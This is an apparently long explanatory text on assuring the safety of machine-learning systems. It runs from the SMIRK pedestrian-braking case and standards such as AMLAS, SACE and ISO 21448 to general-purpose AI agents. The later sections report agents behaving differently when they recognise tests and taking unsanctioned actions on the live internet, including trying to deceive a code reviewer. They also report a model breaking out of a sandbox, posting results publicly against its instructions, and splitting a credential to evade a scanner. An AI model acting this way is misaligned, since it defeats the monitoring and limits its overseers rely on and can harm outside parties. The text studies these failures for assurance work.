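The boundary of the domain may be too vague for a sensor to detect easily. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, with no clear moment when the robot should stop. One remedy is a safety margin. A drone that can fly in steady winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit.

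The claim about versions is the easiest to check, but it is also easy to overlook. Engineers often round a network's weights to fit it on a small computer, and the rounded network can give different answers from the one they tested.

### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turned claims of this kind into a method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for one part of the argument. A detailed public example is SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and stressed that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

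SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, the car brakes as hard as it can. The team worked through the stages as follows:

1. They fixed the component's purpose and its operational design domain (ODD), which they kept very small: single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
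2. They started from the requirement to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and derived limits for the network. It may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, for example, and may report false ones in at most 0.1 percent of pictures within 80 metres.
3. They generated the data. Eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue each moved through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, stood for objects the car shouldn't brake for.
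4. They trained the network on three figures and one shape, then checked it on two more figures and two more shapes.
5. Engineers who had taken no part in the training tested the network on the last two shapes and three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.
6. They put the network into the complete braking system, ran 38 simulated scenarios and recorded its known weaknesses, such as pedestrians partly outside the picture.

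Dividing the data by figure made the test harder than a random division would have. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random division would have put near-copies of the training pictures into the test. Here the network received no pictures of children until the final test.

Within 80 metres, the network missed pedestrians in only 210 of about 152,000 pictures. But it made 330 false detections, about twice the limit. Roughly half of these were of pyramids, and the rest were of children whom the network found but outlined too inaccurately to count as correct.

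SMIRK has a "safety cage" to filter out false detections. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the part of the picture around the supposed pedestrian and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learned from the training pictures, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar objects badly. SMIRK ignores any object that the autoencoder rebuilds badly enough. The cage cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Within 50 metres, 3.2 percent of the pictures now contained a missed pedestrian, still below the limit of 7 percent.

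The team's hazard analysis explains why they accepted this trade-off. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but a driver can do nothing about a car that suddenly brakes for a traffic cone. The same trade-off would be bad for the courier, which has no driver, so identical test results could support one safety case and undermine another.

SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and never braked in the 13 with a plain shape. It still hit two pedestrians, one at almost full speed, because they started only 15 or 20 metres away. Both runs count as passes because SMIRK is required to brake, not to avoid the collision.

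The team could easily support the claim that their data represent the domain, because they defined who might be on the road by the simulator's catalogue. The catalogue's only children are boys and its only road workers are men. Borg and colleagues also concede that their non-pedestrian examples have little variety, since the simulator contains only what somebody puts in it. So although the safety case is good evidence that engineers can carry out AMLAS from start to finish, it is very little evidence of how such a network would perform on a real country road with dogs, bin bags and shadows.

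### From the component to the whole machine

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. The safety case must also show that those requirements are the right ones, and that the machine is safe if its components meet them. The SACE guidance from York, revised in July 2026, covers that part of the argument.

SACE splits the top claim into two claims, that the machine is safe enough inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe enough outside it. Inside that context, engineers look for hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine. In Waymo's school-bus fault, the situation was a stop behind a bus, the surroundings included flashing red lights, and the decision was to get out of the way. Stopping behind a bus is not dangerous by itself, and neither is getting out of the way, which a car should do for an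 ambulance. An engineer who examined the stop and the decision separately could easily miss the hazard.

Next the engineers write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the machine must behave to keep these hazards under control. They translate it into requirements for the whole machine, then its subsystems, and finally its components. At each level they have to show that the new requirements preserve the meaning of those at the level above, and that the design hasn't introduced new ways to fail. When they reach a learned component, they switch to AMLAS.

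The other half of the argument assumes that the machine will sometimes leave its domain. One of SACE's examples is a flash flood, which can put a car outside its domain before it can avoid the water, much as happened to the Waymo car in San Antonio. Engineers have to plan what the machine does next. Returning to the domain may be enough for a submarine robot that has sunk too deep, but a car may be unable to return when the weather has put it outside. Handing over to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which human drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 60 km/h, the car covers almost 600 metres in that time.

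Most of the July 2026 changes concern the final stage, verification. For each requirement, engineers now justify using tests, formal proofs or both. If they use tests, they argue that the machine passed, that the tests were sufficient for the domain, and that the people, tools and test platform were trustworthy. If they use proofs, they argue that the proved property captures the requirement and that the mathematical model resembles the real machine. The ACAS Xu proofs would probably be judged rigorous, but engineers would still have to explain how a warning less than a second before impact serves the requirement to keep aircraft apart.

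SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it covers only the work that engineers do before deployment. A later software update that changes how a car predicts other drivers' intentions, like Waymo's in August 2025, can invalidate the safety argument, so the company also needs a procedure for reopening it.

### What regulators and standards ask for

AMLAS and SACE are voluntary guidance from a university. Developers of cars and aircraft also have to consider documents from standards bodies and regulators. These documents have many overlapping requirements but differ in scope and official status.

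| Document | Scope | Main demand | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Learned components in aviation | Evidence for every step from the data requirements to the installed network | Guidance since 2021, extended in March 2024; formal proposal in November 2025 |
| ISO 21448 | Driving functions, whether coded or learned | Low enough risk from functions that are dangerous even when nothing has broken | International standard since June 2022 |
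| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Safety requirements, managed data sets and a safety argument for the component | Publicly available specification since December 2024 |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, whereas older car standards dealt mainly with malfunctions. For example, a camera network can mistake a child for a snowdrift while working as built. Under the standard, developers must test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the function or restrict its use. SMIRK's team used this process to derive their requirements and AMLAS to organise the evidence for the network, and found that the two worked well together.

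ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to the AI component itself, so it is closer to AMLAS. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues before it has the agreement needed for a full standard. A PAS is initially valid for three years, so the committee has until the end of 2027 to renew this one, convert it to a full standard or withdraw it.

EASA's version is the most detailed about learning. EASA asks developers to show that a network's performance will carry over to new data, and to verify the network after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. The second check provides direct evidence on whether the tested version is the one in use. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but does not yet cover more independent ones. EASA's November 2025 proposal was a step towards formal rules, but developers can rely on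 such a proposal to show compliance only after a further decision by the agency.

None of the three documents gives a general figure for how much data or testing is enough. As Borg and colleagues say of ISO 21448, each organisation has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. That makes sense for documents that cover many products, but it means two companies can follow the same standard and produce safety cases of very different strength.

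### Trusting the network or guarding it

EASA's learning assurance and AMLAS aim to justify confidence in the learned component. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby doubt that this can be enough for critical systems. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that conventional assurance depends on thoroughly understanding how critical components behave, and that nobody can understand learned components that well. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, some of them built and checked by conventional methods, that can take over when it fails.

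Much of the evidence on testing supports using simple coded monitors alongside learned components. Failure-free driving can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time, neuron coverage is a weak indicator of faults, and retraining can invalidate what engineers have established about a network. A few hundred lines of code that stop the robot if it exceeds a speed limit don't have these problems. Engineers can trace the code to a requirement, test it to DO-178C and leave it unchanged when they retrain the network.

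The strongest reason for working on the network anyway is that a guard has to detect when to step in, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need their own learned perception to do so. They describe the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. In practice, the York researchers also use guards. SMIRK has a safety cage, and SACE calls for a plan for when things go wrong. The two groups disagree mainly about which part of the argument should provide most of the confidence, and that depends on how often the guard fails at the same time as the network.

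### When the network and its monitor fail together

A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately assured component that checks another during operation and can override it. If the courier's network fails to react to a pedestrian, a monitor that applies the brakes can still prevent the collision. The robot then fails only if both do:

$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{network fails}).$$

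The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the network fails in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the monitor misses 1 percent of dangers. If the two fail independently, the robot fails once in a million encounters.

Both components may have trouble with the same conditions. In the next table, low sun on snow dazzles both of them. Within each row, their failures are independent.

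| Conditions | Share of encounters | Network fails | Monitor misses danger | Both fail, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 99.9% | 0.008% | 1% | 0.8 |
| Low sun on snow | 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 10 |

The network still fails about once in 10,000 encounters, and the monitor still misses about 1 percent of dangers. An engineer who measured each separately and multiplied the results would expect one failure per million encounters. The true figure is almost 11, because the monitor misses nearly 11 percent of the dangers that the network misses. Halving the monitor's misses in low sun would lower the total from 10.8 to 5.8 failures per million encounters, while making it ten times better in a clear view would lower the total only to 10.1.

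Testing the network and monitor together still requires the long tests that made engineers want a monitor. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of the network's failures, testers must see it catch about 300 failures without a miss. If the network fails once per 10,000 encounters, that takes about 3 million encounters. Testers could use the same encounters to show directly that the whole robot fails less than once per million encounters. A simulator can produce network failures much faster, but engineers then have to argue that these failures resemble those on the street.

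The saving depends on an argument that the two components fail for different reasons. For the courier, a laser scanner that stops the robot for any solid object in its path is a good candidate. It doesn't have to recognise a child, and low sun affects it less than it affects a camera. But heavy snowfall may obscure the view of both, and stopping for every snowbank would mean far fewer deliveries. If the engineers add a second network to tell snowbanks from children, they need a safety argument for that network too. Even if the two networks use different sensors, both can fail in snow if their makers collected data only between April and October.

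Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to reduce the trust needed in a monitor's perception, including diverse designs and very small ODDs, each with its own specialised component. Another option is to monitor the conditions instead of the pedestrian. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor of this kind for a self-parking car. It measures factors such as light, rain, fog and speed, and combines these measurements with evidence about the network and its training data to estimate how far to trust the network's detections at that moment.

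They also show how a program can derive limits on these conditions from simulation runs. Some of the limits in their published example are strange. In otherwise identical conditions with little rain, one rule puts a car at 50 km/h outside its domain, while another permits 60 km/h. This probably reflects which runs were in the data. An engineer would have to review such rules before a safety case could depend on them.

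The formula also assumes that the monitor can cause the safe action. SMIRK's cage can only prevent braking, so the car brakes only if both networks agree. The two networks' misses therefore add up instead of multiplying. The detector missed 210 pedestrians, and the cage rejected another 2,762 that the detector had found.

Monitors are most valuable where stopping is safe and a simple measurement shows when to stop. Those conditions hold for a reactor and for much of what a slow delivery robot does. But sudden braking is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, so a car's makers need more confidence in its network.

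### Looking for reasons to disbelieve

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what we already believe. People who have to write an argument that their system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, so she argued that engineers should try to show that it is unsafe.

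The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. It had recently been completed when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that this assumption had undermined their work.

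One reply is to make the counter-arguments part of the safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), call them defeaters and distinguish three kinds. Suppose the courier robot's engineers claim that its network detects pedestrians at dusk, and cite a test in which it missed one pedestrian in 1,000. A video of the robot ignoring somebody at dusk would *rebut* the claim. Wrong labels in the test data would *undermine* the evidence. Test pictures taken only in June would *undercut* the reasoning, because the test result could be correct and still not support the claim for December. Bloomfield and Rushby also build defeaters into their approach to safety cases. The engineers record each doubt, investigate it, and then either refute it, change the system or openly accept the remaining risk.

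A list of defeaters doesn't remove the bias, because authors can choose ones that are easy to answer. The list works better if someone with no stake in the result adds to it. That person needs access to the evidence, which companies rarely give. SMIRK is an exception, and its published figures are enough to raise at least three defeaters.

Borg and colleagues chose 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios. They say that these include every pair of levels from different factors, but that would take at least 30 scenarios, because the pedestrian's appearance has six levels and the crossing angle has five. One missing pair is the businesswoman walking directly away from the car.

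Another concerns a limit on repeated misses. The written requirement is that the component misses a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-picture sequences, but the table of results applies a limit of 3 percent. The network alone has a rate of 0.13 percent, which meets both limits. With the safety cage, the rate is 2.3 percent, which meets only the 3 percent limit. One of the two limits may be a mistake, and whether SMIRK meets its requirements depends on which limit is correct.

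The third concerns the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 pictures in which the cage rejected a pedestrian the network had found. All of these rejections happened within 50 metres. Each pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, so the worker appears in roughly 29,000 pictures at that range, and SMIRK misses him in about 9 percent of them. The limit of 7 percent applies to all pedestrians together, but the team also required the component to identify people whatever their appearance. The one group they checked separately against the limits was children, on whom the network by itself had done worst.

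The worker's clothes may be the reason, since the autoencoder was trained on only three figures, none of them dressed for roadworks. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single bad image could stop the car from braking for him. SMIRK braked for the worker in all four of his simulated scenarios, and again when the team repeated each one with its numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10 percent, but eight runs are far too few to rule out such a failure.

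## General-purpose AI agents, whose situations cannot be listed

SMIRK's developers kept its domain small enough that they could describe everything the system would encounter. Nobody can write such a description for a general-purpose AI agent. Such an agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text) connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

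Suppose the courier company uses a general-purpose agent to handle complaints. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up deliveries, pays refunds and writes replies. The company chose this job but doesn't control what customers send. One may write about a wet parcel, another may attach a forty-page legal letter, and a third may try to trick the agent into refunding a delivery that never happened. Testers could list factors such as language, tone and type of complaint, and test every pair of their levels, but the emails would still vary without limit. Another company may use the same model for a different job, such as auditing its accounts.

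The number of cases is as much of a problem as their variety. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 queries. A model within that limit could still fail almost a million times in a billion queries.

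### How close a pass came to failure

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce 99 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, call the chance of the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Like the distance by which a simulated robot misses a child, it shows how close a passed test came to failure. Their method uses these near-failures to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries:

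1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, either by generating many answers or by calculating the model's probability of giving one particular answer.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
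5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then

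$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where the fitted line determines the constants $C$ and $k$.

Suppose the tenth-highest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and the highest has $10^{-2}$. The exponent halves as the queries become ten times rarer, and the forecast continues the halving:

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | measured |
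| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.32 | forecast |

If all the queries follow this curve, an ordinary test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries has about a 94 percent chance of finding no harmful answers. The same test with 100,000 queries would produce five or six harmful answers on average.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, including some that used only 100 queries, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close.

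The other 28 percent of forecasts, which were off by more than a factor of ten, must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the average error across all these tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

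In another experiment, closer to what an agent's owner might worry about, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind a company gives a model before customers use it. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and used a small sample of the instructions to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. Jones and colleagues concede that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

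All these forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the sample, but users often reword requests that fail. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already show the pattern of the rarest cases. If one email in 50,000 contains a phrase that triggers a separate fault, a sample of 1,000 has a 98 percent chance of missing it, and the fitted line then won't reflect that fault. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the sample, because a larger check would have cost too much. Checking forecasts for agents would cost even more, since a single run can take hours.

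### When the test is itself a circumstance

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the uniformity hypothesis fails between tested and untested cases, even when they look alike to the testers. Splitting the cases into finer groups doesn't help, because every case the testers run is still a test.

Coded systems can also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected a laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Somebody had written that rule, so investigators could look for it in the code, but a language model has no such line to find.

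Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 tasks that it treats as real, and never in a task that it treats as a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, it will treat 3,000 of 30,000 test runs as real, and testers can expect to see three violations. They would estimate a rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises 99.9 percent of tests, there is a 97 percent chance that testers will see no violations. The zero-failure rule would then let them claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, when it is actually ten times that.

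To correct for this, testers would need to know how often the model recognises a test. One source of evidence is the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. Researchers at OpenAI found an increase in "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. It rose in alignment tests (which check whether a model acts as its developers intend), capability tests and games. They don't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring. They also warn that it may not stay readable in the chain of thought. Counting written remarks about tests therefore gives only a minimum for how often the model recognises one. A falling count could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or that it has stopped writing about them.

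Testers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work for long periods, which misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is useful evidence about known kinds of failure, but OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

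### Ten runs out of 122

It is also hard to judge, after something has gone wrong, whether an agent recognised that it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this in July 2026, when it gave seven models a computer-security challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

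Ten out of 122 is 8 percent. If we treat the runs as independent and alike, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 4 to 14 percent. But the runs weren't alike:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

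The pooled rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, much as a network's accuracy on pets depends on the mix of dogs and cats. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, we would expect about 26 to include unsanctioned actions instead of ten.

Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

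The intervals also account only for chance variation within this test. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage transgressions, though some agents transgressed even when they had what they needed. Running the same challenge another 10,000 times would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make them more relevant to an agent that answers complaints.

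The rate in ordinary use may be far lower, but even if it were 10,000 times lower, a million runs a day would still produce about eight incidents daily. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also can't say when the agents understood that their actions were real. If they mistook the live internet for part of a fictional exercise, the test may overstate how likely they are to behave this way outside one.

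The ten runs do show that the behaviour is possible, which can be concluded without an operational profile. This matters because the easiest safety argument for a general-purpose model has been that it can't do the harmful thing in any situation, so nobody has to list the situations. In 2024, AISI considered capability tests sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. That argument stops holding as models improve. AISI admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

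### Safety cases without a fixed context

Developers who cannot argue from inability need a fuller safety case, which has to name the context it applies to. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both keep this requirement for advanced AI models. For the complaints agent, "answers customers' emails" is a context, but it leaves the contents of the emails mostly unspecified. For the underlying model, the context is whatever its users think of using it for.

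OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The developer chooses the tasks, tools and network connections in training, so it can describe them much better than it can describe public use. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express notes. They do call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block progress.

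*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) on a Chinese financial news site, describes more of the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The dissent report should help with the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about, although the report's writer still works for the company. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same concern about bias for AI. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that developers can easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

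Outsiders now have some access to the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes this but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

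- Training did not give models an incentive to do so.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attempts to provoke it don't produce such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

If an assessor were 90 percent confident in each claim, the confidence that all four hold could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Here they overlap heavily, because clean tests and a clean internal record both lose much of their value if a model's reasoning can go undetected. In the same way, 30,000 apparently safe deliveries lose much of their value if the robot's records miss half its failures. The claim about detection therefore deserves the most scrutiny. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), an earlier attempt at such an argument, acknowledges that it lacks details a strong case would need.

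### Listing the tools instead of the tasks

The courier company can't list the emails its agent will receive, but it can list the actions the agent is able to take. Suppose a coded payment service rejects any refund above 50 euros and caps each day's total at 5,000 euros. Then no email can make the agent pay out more than that in a day. Like a coded speed limit on the courier robot, this cap still holds after somebody retrains the model. It doesn't prevent other harms, such as the agent sending one customer's address to another.

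The company can also narrow the inputs, for example by accepting complaints only through a form that asks for a delivery number and offers a choice of six problems. This restores something like an operational design domain, from which testers can draw samples and estimate failure rates. But the company then loses much of what it wanted from a general-purpose agent.

Developers are applying the same idea to access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then cut its frontier training off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying mainly on containment and monitoring during training, and more on evidence of the model's alignment as the model gains access. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access for each evaluation.

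Unlike a road vehicle at the edge of its domain, an agent may search for a way through its boundary. OpenAI reports that its earlier models gave up when a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) blocked them. A later, long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in one, then published its results on a public site although its instructions were to post them only internally. In another case, after a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when its program ran, so that the scanner wouldn't find it whole. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity.

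Ordinary use is therefore a poor test of such a boundary, just as random simulation was a poor test of the collision-avoidance system whose failures only a directed search revealed. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its containment. If they find no weakness, that is evidence only about attackers of similar ability, so engineers have to repeat the test when a more capable model arrives.

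Restrictions also achieve more with some tools than with others. A refund service can do one thing, so engineers can state its worst outcome in a sentence. An agent that can write programs and run them from a command line has about as many possible actions as its users have possible requests.
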